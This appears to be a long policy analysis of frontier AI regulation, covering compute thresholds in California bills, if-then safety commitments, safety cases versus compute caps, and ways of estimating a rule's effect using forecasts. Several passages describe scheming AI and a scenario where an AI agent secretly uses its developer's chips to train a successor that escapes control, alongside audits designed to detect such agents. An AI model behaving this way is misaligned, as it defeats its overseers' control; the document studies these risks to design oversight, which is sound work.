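This problem may already affect a bill that California legislators introduced in December 2026. SB 27 would restrict how the largest developers use new models for AI research, but only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a new model below the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that the bill would let developers use. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

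A fixed compute threshold may miss a growing number of dangerous models as dangerous abilities come to require less compute. It may also cover more harmless models as chips improve and more companies can afford to use 10^26 operations for ordinary products.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend whether to change them. It has to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. But the definition of "frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development. If the largest training runs keep growing, the department may recommend a higher compute threshold, even though the compute needed for a dangerous ability is falling. The legislature seems to have seen this difficulty, because it wrote in its findings that models behind the frontier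 may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that another law may then be necessary.

The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass any change. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Californian bills usually take effect the following January, and that faster action generally needs a two-thirds vote or a special route. A number proposed in January 2027 might therefore not apply until January 2028. By then, in the example, the compute needed for the dangerous ability would have fallen by another two thirds.

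An agency can usually update a threshold faster than a legislature. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. In New York, the amended RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators could also write the update into the law, for example by lowering the threshold each year to match an independent body's measurement of how much algorithms have improved. This would keep the threshold tied to ability without a yearly vote, but it would depend on a measurement that companies have reason to dispute.

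### A trigger is a test that makes mistakes

Any trigger will misjudge whether some models need attention. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a rule flags 4 of them along with 20 safe ones. The rule misses one of the five dangerous models, and only 4 of its 24 flags are correct. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

| Threshold | Dangerous models flagged (of 5) | Safe models flagged (of 95) | Flags that are right |
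|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Middle | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| High | 2 | 4 | 33% |

The low threshold catches one more dangerous model than the middle one but flags 25 more safe ones, so it is better if a miss is more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The high threshold flags 16 fewer safe models than the middle one but misses two more dangerous ones, so it is better only if a miss is less than 8 times as bad as a false alarm. Between those ratios, the middle threshold is best.

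How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the rule requires. If a flagged developer only has to run more tests, a low threshold is sensible. If it has to stop work for a year, regulators will want stronger evidence first. A rule can combine the two by requiring tests above a low threshold and stopping work only on models the tests flag. Suppose developers test all 50 models above the low threshold, and the tests flag 4 of the 5 dangerous models and 5 of the 45 safe ones. The rule would then stop work on 5 safe models, instead of the 20 flagged at the middle threshold. SB 53 works roughly like this, since compute and revenue determine which companies must assess their models, and each company's own framework determines what happens next.

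Real regulators can't fill in such a table, because they don't know which models are dangerous. They can still estimate parts of it. For example, an auditor could train models to have hidden dangerous abilities and see how often the test finds them. A high detection rate would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the test can find dangers nobody has thought of.

### If-then commitments

Company safety frameworks consist mostly of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated protective step if a model reaches a stated capability. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing the model. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

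The frameworks that SB 53 requires cover similar matters. Large developers must describe their capability thresholds, the protections they will apply, and how they review those protections before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also explain how they use outside assessors, protect model weights and respond to incidents. Each company chooses its own thresholds. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Moses points out that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

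An if-then commitment needs a safety margin, because a model may become dangerous between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, scores rise by 4 points a month and the company tests every three months. A model could gain 12 points between tests, so the company should act when a model scores 68. If its safeguards take six months to build, it should start building them at a score of 44, which is 80 − 4 × (3 + 6).

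Some safeguards take much longer to prepare. Clymer and colleagues say most of the safety practices they considered need more than two years. If scores rise 4 points a month, a company would have to start more than 96 points before the danger level, which on this scale is before any model scored above zero. For such slow work, a fixed starting date is better than a capability trigger.

The promise also has to cover a model that reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. If the company promises only to "take appropriate measures", staff will have to decide what that means when a valuable product is waiting for release. A clearer commitment names the person who decides, forbids the release until the safeguards pass a defined test, and specifies whether employees may keep using the model in the meantime.

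### Gating models or capping research compute

Under a stricter kind of if-then rule, the developer must present a safety case before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model won't cause serious harm. If outside reviewers are not convinced, the developer can't release the model.

Amodei has moved in this direction. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that transparency laws, chip export controls and better data on jobs "are not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His November essay added speed limits, so he now supports both gates and a slower pace.

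Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that gates would currently fail. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to approve. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval.

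*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* discusses a target of 0.25% existential risk. Even under very optimistic assumptions, a developer would need further evidence that was 13 times as likely to appear if the AI was safe as if it wasn't, enough to reduce a risk of about 3% to 0.25%. If there were a 20% chance that the AI was scheming, or secretly working against its developer, reducing that chance to 0.25% would take evidence about 100 times as likely to come from a safe AI as from a scheming one. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence by this standard, because a scheming AI would also try to behave well.

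Westover's other main objection would apply even if reviewers made no mistakes. A gate blocks dangerous releases, but foreign spies could steal a company's methods without any release. It may also stop a company too late, when the danger is already close. And rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, while slowing down now would show that it is serious.

Westover would start with limits that don't depend on proving danger. One is a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. Another is a cap on the computing power companies may use for such research, perhaps at zero or 10% of the level at the end of 2026.

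In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) explain how a cap could work. A company would log every job on its chips and convert hours on different chips into a common unit. It would then classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable, and an independent auditor would check the results. In their illustration, a company reduces its research on capabilities from 64% of its compute to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own improvement) by a year.

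But caps need judgement too. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, since many experiments improve both safety and capabilities. To address this, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish nearly all of the resulting code and findings. A company that used this share to improve capabilities would be making discoveries its rivals could use. Full publication could make companies unwilling to use their best methods in safety experiments, so the proposal allows some exceptions.

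Caps can also slow development at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while AI is relatively weak, although time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and the AI can help with safety research. Under a cap, a company also gains nothing by choosing a safer but more expensive design. For these reasons, the group considered a ceiling on risk the best regime in principle, if governments could run it competently.

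Its example was a ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would create a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The group offered this as an improvement on 75% without the rule. That is still extremely high, and small errors in the monthly estimates would change it a lot. If assessors reported 1% when the true figure was 2%, the total would be about 66%.

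Westover's post comes from the same group, and the disagreement is mostly about timing. Both posts favour developing better risk assessment, and the August post already recommended starting with simpler limits. That order seems right while nobody can show how often reviewers mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Auditors can count chip-hours now, even if some classifications are debatable. The case for gates will be stronger if reviewers can reliably find dangers that auditors have planted in test models.

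### Rules written for developers

Some authors write rules for developers to adopt without waiting for a law. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warns that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable and so bring dangerous systems closer. The paper advises researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, which means avoiding work that mainly advances capabilities.

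A researcher can partly check this by measuring both safety and general ability. If one method raises a safety score by 10 points and a general ability score by 1, while another raises both by 10, the first fits the advice better. But the result depends on which tests the researcher chooses, and an improvement that looks harmless today may later help build stronger models.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also measure reliability in "nines". If a system works with probability p, its number of nines is −log10(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely. They argue that when a single failure would be permanent, reliability should keep improving however high it already is. This rule gives developers a direction but doesn't specify when a model is safe enough to release.

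*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) gives almost the opposite advice about capabilities. It sets priorities for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Until AI greatly speeds up AI research, Magma should increase its models' capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparing for later dangers instead of reducing current ones. The preparations are raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and introducing extreme security. Once AI has sped up research that much, Magma might hand its research over to trustworthy AI, join a coordinated pause, or destroy its own ability to compete so that rivals feel less pressure.

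The plan assumes that automated AI research is close and that software improvements alone might quickly produce superhuman AI. If so, a careful company at the front could have more influence than one that fell behind. But the advice depends on the company being right that it is the responsible one. If four rival companies all believe they are Magma, all four will speed up. A rule meant only for careful developers therefore needs a test of carefulness that a careless company would fail.

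Clymer and Duan's *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, applies to every frontier developer. It recommends that by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research, its staff should still thoroughly understand how its models are trained and tested and be able to detect agents misusing large amounts of compute.

The other two recommendations apply by the time AI can rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level. Roughly, this means that within about a year it could become able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. It would do so using less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, developers should quickly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks, and should be able to protect their software from well-resourced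 attackers and from the AI itself.

Clymer and colleagues describe these thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They give no measurement for the later threshold because they think nobody can specify the relevant evidence in advance. Without one, a developer and a regulator could accept the recommendations and still disagree about whether the deadline had passed.

### Deciding who is bound

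A rule for every developer would burden small companies that pose little risk, so most laws apply their heaviest duties only to large ones. SB 53 counts a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a company can't avoid the $500 million threshold by splitting into smaller firms. But a start-up with few customers and billions of dollars from investors could train a frontier model and still count as small. It would have to publish basic information about the model, but not a safety framework. SB 27 would count spending on frontier AI research instead of revenue, with a threshold of $1 billion a year.

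A rule that binds only the largest companies also leaves a gap if others can do the restricted work for them. Lifland and colleagues worry that start-ups could use a large developer's newest models for AI research without any delay, and that the developer would then get the results.

State laws also face uncertainty because an executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an updated bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal floor for AI legislation and recognise self-improving AI as a separate catastrophic risk. A company can avoid the legal dispute by adopting a rule voluntarily, but the rule then binds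 only that company.

### Precise rules, broad standards and exceptions

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a precise rule, while a duty to drive carefully is a broad standard. Drivers can check the speed limit in advance, but they may obey it and still drive dangerously in fog. The duty to drive carefully also applies in fog, but drivers and police may disagree about what it requires.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. But New York's governor complained that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as DWT reports. Vague standards are also easier to apply unfairly. A regulator who dislikes a company could reject its safety case and accept a similar one from a rival, and the bias would be hard to prove. A compute cap would be harder to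 abuse this way because the same percentage applies to everyone.

Precision is most useful for the parts of a rule that people must apply quickly or that companies have a strong incentive to dispute, such as the trigger and the deadline. A broad standard works better for dangers that nobody can list in advance. SB 53 sets an exact compute threshold and a much broader duty to manage "foreseeable and material" risks.

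Exceptions make a rule easier to follow but can also exempt dangerous cases. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. It also lets the state accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, so that companies don't have to report twice. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a much wider exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This keeps OpenAI from competing at a disadvantage, but it could weaken the company's safeguards when less careful companies are catching up.

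A narrow exception states who may use it, for what purpose and how soon they must tell the auditor. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from limits on using new models, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to evade.

### Deciding when the rule ends

A rule can end on a fixed date, when a stated condition is met, or when legislators repeal it. An end date can keep an outdated rule from surviving just because repealing it takes effort, but it can also let a useful protection lapse because legislators are too busy or deadlocked to renew it.

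Some rules become stricter over time if nobody changes them. Westover mentions two possible limits on the models that companies may use for AI research. A six-month delay would always allow models that are at least six months old. Under a ban on models made after January 2026, the newest model allowed would be at least one year old in January 2027 and at least two years old in January 2028. The ban therefore needs an end date more than the delay does.

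An observable condition can be a better end point for a rule than a date. For example, a rule could last "until independent auditors have found at least 95% of the faults planted in test models for four quarters in a row", which gives developers something to work towards. A rule that lasts "until AI is safe" would leave companies and regulators arguing indefinitely. Legislators could add a final date in case the auditors never reach the standard, and require a vote on whether to continue the rule.

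### Turning a recommendation into a checkable rule

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* recommends that developers have "robust tools to detect internal AI agents egregiously misusing compute". Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "robust" or "egregious". The table shows how a regulator might rewrite the recommendation. The numbers are invented, and the job log is the kind that Larsen and Dean propose.

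| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Any AI developer with annual revenue or research spending above $500 million |
| Trigger | AI agents can start jobs on the developer's chips without an employee's approval |
| Required action | Log every job an agent starts. If an agent uses more than 1,000 chip-hours in a day without approval, stop its jobs within 24 hours and suspend its access until an employee has reviewed them |
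| Check | Each quarter, an outside auditor secretly starts 20 unapproved jobs above the limit. The developer must stop at least 18 of them within 24 hours |
| Exception | Work needed to contain a security breach, if the developer tells the auditor within 48 hours |
| End | Two years after the rule takes effect, unless the regulator publishes the audit results and renews it |

The check can fail a developer that catches most planted jobs or pass one that misses many. If each planted job has the same independent chance of being caught, a developer that catches 95% of them will pass about 92% of the time, and one that catches 70% will pass about 4% of the time. If the auditor planted five jobs and required the developer to stop four, the developer that catches 70% would pass about 53% of the time.

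The regulator would have to adjust the 1,000-hour limit after a trial. If the limit is too high, an agent could do dangerous research without exceeding it. If it is too low, employees will spend much of their time approving harmless jobs and may stop reviewing them carefully.

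## Estimating the effect before adopting the rule

Developers could follow a precise rule about logging their AI agents' jobs without making a catastrophe any less likely. Before adopting such a rule, a regulator can estimate its effect by describing one way a catastrophe could happen, finding the step the rule would interrupt and working out how much risk would remain. The regulator can also ask forecasters how likely the catastrophe is with and without the rule. Both methods depend on judgement, and there is now some evidence about how good it is.

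### Working through an example

Suppose a developer lets AI agents start jobs on its chips, and one agent has goals the developer didn't intend. The agent secretly uses the chips to train a more capable successor with the same goals. The successor copies itself to computers outside the company, and people lose control of it. The logging rule would interrupt this route at the step that needs a lot of computing power, because the developer would notice the unapproved jobs and stop them. The rule would not stop a terrorist from using a model to design a virus.

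The table estimates the rule's effect using invented numbers.

| Question | Answer | Percentage points of risk |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe without the rule? | 5% | 5.00 |
| How much of that risk follows this route? | 40% | 2.00 |
| How much of the risk on this route comes from developers who would comply? | 60% | 1.20 |
| How much of those developers' risk would the rule stop? | 30% | 0.36 |
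| How much new risk would the rule create elsewhere? | 0.10 points | −0.10 |
| Net reduction | | 0.26 |

The chance of catastrophe falls from 5% to 4.74%.

The 30% has to leave out anything developers would have done anyway. Suppose logging halves the risk at a developer that wouldn't otherwise do it, but 40% of the risk comes from developers that already keep logs. The rule changes nothing at those developers and halves the other 60%, so it cuts the total risk by 30%. A regulator who forgot about the existing logs would use 50% instead and calculate a net reduction of 0.50 points, almost twice the right answer.

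The 30% should also include only catastrophes that the rule prevents permanently. If a developer catches one faulty agent and then trains another with the same fault, the rule may only have postponed the catastrophe.

The rule could create new risk if research moves to developers it doesn't cover, or if employees become less careful because they trust the logs. Regulators easily forget to account for this risk because it involves people and places the rule doesn't mention.

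The regulator should then make the same estimate for the best realistic alternative. If the regulator could just as easily have required employees to approve every large job, and that would have cut the risk by 0.20 points, the logging rule is better by only 0.06 points.

### Which estimates matter most

Nobody knows any of these inputs precisely, so the next table varies them one at a time. The ranges are invented, except the one for baseline risk, which comes from the surveys described earlier. In those surveys, the median AI expert gave 2% if progress is slow and the median AI safety leader gave 25%, though the two groups answered somewhat different questions.

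| Input | Range | Net reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 2% to 25% | 0.04 to 1.70 |
| Share of risk on this route | 20% to 60% | 0.08 to 0.44 |
| Share from developers who comply | 40% to 80% | 0.14 to 0.38 |
| Share that the rule stops | 5% to 50% | −0.04 to 0.50 |
| New risk elsewhere | 0.50 to 0.02 points | −0.14 to 0.34 |

The baseline risk affects the size of the estimate most, but it probably doesn't determine whether the rule helps or harms, because a more dangerous world would also make the new risk larger. If the new risk is always 2% of the baseline, the net reduction stays positive, ranging from 0.10 to 1.30 points. People who disagree greatly about the danger from AI can therefore agree that a rule reduces it.

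The rule is harmful if it stops less than about 8% of the compliers' risk, or if it creates more than 0.36 points of new risk. A regulator deciding whether to adopt it should therefore spend most effort on estimating these two quantities. Some of the evidence is easy to collect. For example, auditors could run a trial with planted jobs to learn how often developers catch them, and interview research staff about where they would take work that the rule slowed down.

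### The effect on large benefits

A regulator can use the same steps to estimate the rule's effect on a benefit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will end most serious disease, and 80% of that chance, or 40 percentage points, depends on developers who would comply with the rule. If the rule makes them permanently abandon 0.1% of those 40 points, the chance falls by 0.04 points. But the rule also prevents catastrophe in some cases, and slightly more than half of those would then bring the benefit, which adds about 0.14 points. On balance, the chance of the benefit rises by about 0.10 points.

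The answer depends mostly on what share of work developers abandon for good. If the share is 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the loss rises to 0.20 points and the rule makes the benefit slightly less likely overall.

The rule may also delay the benefit. If checking agents' jobs slows compliant developers by a month, and those developers account for 80% of the chance of success, the average delay is about 24 days. The AI Futures Project's simulations are one way to estimate such delays, and Bostrom's model of life expectancy is one way to compare them with the reduction in risk. When the baseline risk is 5% and success would let people live for 1,400 years, a month's delay is as bad for people now alive as about 0.19 percentage points of added risk, so 24 days is as bad as about 0.15 points. The rule's reduction in risk still exceeds this by 0.11 points. If only humanity's survival matters, and the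 annual risk from other causes is 0.1%, the same delay is equivalent to less than 0.01 points.

### Forecasts about nuclear policies

Researchers have asked large groups of forecasters to estimate a risk with and without particular policies. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

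A month or more later, almost all of them answered a second survey about policies. The table shows how much the median participant thought each policy would reduce the risk, as a proportion of that participant's starting estimate. It also shows how likely the median expert thought governments were to adopt the policy.

| Policy | Reduction (experts) | Reduction (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) |
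|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons might be used by accident | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, with high-risk uses suspended | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% |
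| Treaty to stop producing material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six policies | 50% | 42% | Not asked |

Experts and superforecasters both thought the communications network would help most. They disagreed much more about how many percentage points it would remove, because their starting estimates were so different. The median estimate of the reduction was 0.85 points among experts and 0.1 among superforecasters. A government could reasonably use these answers to decide which of the six policies to pursue first, but they are a weak basis for deciding how much to spend.

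The answers about all six policies together are a useful check on the separate ones. If each policy cut the remaining risk by the experts' median estimate, the six would leave about 35% of it. The experts expected 50% to remain, so they probably thought that some of the policies would prevent the same wars. Anyone who adds up the effects of several AI rules could overstate the total by ignoring this kind of overlap. For superforecasters, the same calculation leaves 64% of the risk, slightly more than the 58% they gave for the whole set, but medians don't multiply exactly, so the difference may mean nothing.

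Williams and colleagues also asked how much $500 million would help a nonprofit get each policy adopted. For the communications network, the median expert thought the money would raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. Multiplying that 10-point increase by the 0.85-point reduction gives an expected benefit of about 0.085 points. The superforecasters' answers give about 0.008 points, a tenth as much. Campaigning for a rule usually has a far smaller effect than the rule itself because it only raises the chance of adoption. The figures are illustrative, because the researchers warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. They also didn't ask about wars that would kill many more than 10 million people, and preventing those could account for much of a policy's value.

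A minority thought that some policies would be harmful. Eight percent of experts and 11% of superforecasters expected that ending the president's sole authority to launch would increase the risk. They argued that it would slow America's response in a crisis and make its deterrent less credible. A median reduction of 10% doesn't show this disagreement, so researchers should also publish the full range of answers.

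The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. But most participants lived in the United States or western Europe, few had worked in government, and hardly any came from Russia, China or Korea. Their estimates of whether those countries' governments would use a new communications network are therefore less reliable than a reader might assume from the number of participants.

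### Forecasts about AI and biological weapons

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

The researchers then asked the participants to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.25%. With two sets of safeguards in place, it fell to 0.4%. AI companies would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and prevent users from getting around their restrictions, and companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would be legally required to screen their customers and orders.

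The safeguards therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or nearly 90%. This supports defending at two stages, since someone who gets instructions from a model still needs materials. It doesn't show how much an AI company could achieve alone, because the 0.4% also depends on the DNA companies.

Later events showed how difficult the forecasts were. The median expert thought the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

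The nonprofit Active Site then ran a randomised trial to test whether models available in the summer of 2025 helped novices with real laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. In the group with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% in the group that also had AI models, some without their usual safeguards. The difference was not statistically significant.

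Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these results. The median prediction was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so the comparison between them is uncertain, but AI helped less than most of the forecasters had expected.

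In one survey, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, and in another they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. A regulator who had relied on the 1.5% forecast would have concluded in 2025 that the risk had risen fivefold. Yet participants in the later survey put the risk of a similar outbreak at only 0.3%, even though AI had already passed the virology test. Some of them may not have known about the test, and they weren't the same people who took the earlier survey. Still, the discrepancy is a reason to distrust forecasts about the effects of events that forecasters have never seen. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable than those in the trial, so its result may not apply to them.

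### Problems with very small probabilities

People's estimates of the probability of a rare event can differ by a factor of 200 or more. A quarter of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. A rule that halved the risk would lower the chance of an outbreak by 0.5 percentage points if that chance were 1%, but by only 0.0025 points if it were 0.005%.

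Most people have little practice telling such small numbers apart, and someone who answers in whole percentages can't express a fall from 5% to 4.74%. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how much a rule would change the risk proportionally. They can also ask about each step separately, because questions such as "What share of large developers would comply?" have answers of a more familiar size, such as 60%.

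Breaking up the question also lets us check some of the forecasts sooner. We can check a forecast about compliance within a year, but we may have to wait until 2045 to check one about catastrophe by that date. Even then, the absence of a catastrophe would barely distinguish someone who said 1% from someone who said 5%. The evidence that some people forecast well comes mostly from questions about the next one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

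### When adopting a rule is a sign of danger

Forecasters can correctly estimate the chance of catastrophe if legislators adopt a rule and the chance if they don't, but comparing the two can still be seriously misleading about the rule's effect, because legislators are more likely to adopt a strict rule if they have seen something alarming.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of turning out to be very dangerous. Without the rule, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. The rule removes a fifth of the risk in either case. Legislators have an 80% chance of adopting the rule if AI is very dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't.

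If we learn only that legislators adopted the rule, the chance that AI is very dangerous rises from 20% to 67%. The chance of catastrophe is then 11.2%, even with the rule in force, compared with 2.9% if we learn that they didn't adopt it. The rule lowers the overall risk from 5.6% to 4.5%, but this comparison makes it seem to increase the risk almost fourfold.

The bias can also make a rule look more effective than it is. Williams and colleagues give the example of an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. A forecaster might expect less risk because there would be fewer weapons, or because an agreement would mean that relations had improved. The researchers sensibly told participants to count only the first kind of reason, but nobody can be sure that they did.

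Another way to reduce the bias is to describe the danger first and keep it the same in both questions. In the biological survey, participants first supposed that half of non-experts could already make influenza and only then answered questions about safeguards, so they could infer much less from the safeguards about how capable AI had become. Researchers could also ask people to imagine that a legislature passes or rejects the rule by a single vote because one member misses a train, so that forecasters can infer nothing about the danger from the result.

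But better wording can't make both answers checkable. If legislators adopt the rule, nobody will ever observe what would have happened without it.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters usually take more care when they expect someone to score their answers. If a question has no observable answer, researchers can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, each person's best strategy is to look for it too.

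Karger and colleagues tested this in 2021 on questions whose answers they could check, randomly assigning people to receive no score, a score against the truth or a reciprocal score. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, people with reciprocal scores were significantly more accurate than those with no score. They were slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than those scored against the truth, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. In a second study, the researchers used the method on a question with no observable answer, so they couldn't check whether the estimates were right.

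The method can make people try harder, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. In the laboratory trial, the median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to succeed. A virologist who had correctly guessed 5% would have scored poorly at predicting the other virologists' answers, while one who said 40% would have scored extremely well.

In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues asked everyone to predict the median expert's forecasts, hoping for an early sign of who was accurate. Superforecasters were better at predicting what experts would say about a nuclear catastrophe, but experts were better at predicting one another's views on events before 2030. The experts who were worst at predicting the catastrophe estimate had a median forecast of 25% themselves, compared with 2% for the best third, which is some reason to give the highest estimates less weight. But people's scores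 had no significant relationship with how effective they thought the policies were, so the scores gave no reason to prefer the optimists or the sceptics when choosing a policy.

### How good are today's forecasters?

AI can now make many of these forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier, they led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another set of questions.

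This makes it practical to forecast many more things about a proposed rule. A regulator could ask AI systems how likely each company is to comply under 20 different wordings, which would take a panel of people weeks. The choice of systems matters, though. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI forecasters did far worse than the ten best and trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question.

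The contests don't show that people or AI can forecast a rule's effect on human extinction, because they score forecasts on questions whose answers are known fairly soon. Good short-term forecasters may also forecast well over the long term, but there is hardly any evidence either way.

Judging whether a safety measure would work seems to be harder than forecasting the news. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly confident judgements.

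The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed widely, and people agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and most models did about as well as chance. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

These figures measure agreement, so the researchers' favourite proposals might still fail. But they suggest that a single expert's estimate of how much risk a rule would prevent is very weak evidence, and that an AI model's is probably weaker. A regulator would do better to collect several independent estimates, have the experts explain their disagreements to one another, and then ask them to estimate again. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

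### Deciding when the rule might do harm

With inputs this uncertain, a realistic range for a rule's effect will often include zero. The rule may still be better on average than doing nothing, so this alone isn't a reason to reject it. It may be a reason to learn more first. To decide whether that is worthwhile, the regulator can calculate the value of information, which is how much better its decision would be, on average, if it learned more before deciding.

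The rule in the earlier example stops 0.36 points of risk and creates an average of 0.10 points elsewhere. That new risk might depend on whether research moves to careless developers. If there is an 80% chance that research stays where it is and the new risk is only 0.02 points, the rule reduces total risk by 0.34 points in that case. In the other 20% of cases, research moves and the new risk is 0.42 points, so the rule increases total risk by 0.06 points. The average is still a reduction of 0.26 points.

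If the regulator could find out in advance whether the research would move, it would adopt the rule only when the research would stay. The average reduction would then be 80% of 0.34, or 0.272 points. Perfect information is therefore worth only 0.012 points. If the rule's benefits built up evenly over ten years, waiting more than about five months for the answer would do more harm than good.

The result changes if the regulator also counts the delay to medical benefits as equivalent to 0.15 points of risk. The rule is then worth 0.19 points if research stays and −0.21 if it moves, for an average of 0.11. Perfect information would raise the average by 0.042 points, to 0.152, which would justify a wait of more than two and a half years. Information is more valuable here because the bad outcome is much worse and the rule's average value is closer to zero.

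Real studies are imperfect, which can make them worthless. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of correctly predicting whether research will move. If the regulator ignores the delay to benefits, it should adopt the rule even when the study predicts that research will move, because the rule still reduces risk by 0.14 points on average. There is then no reason to run the study, because it can't change the decision. If the regulator counts the delay, the study is worth about 0.003 points, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth about 0.023 points.

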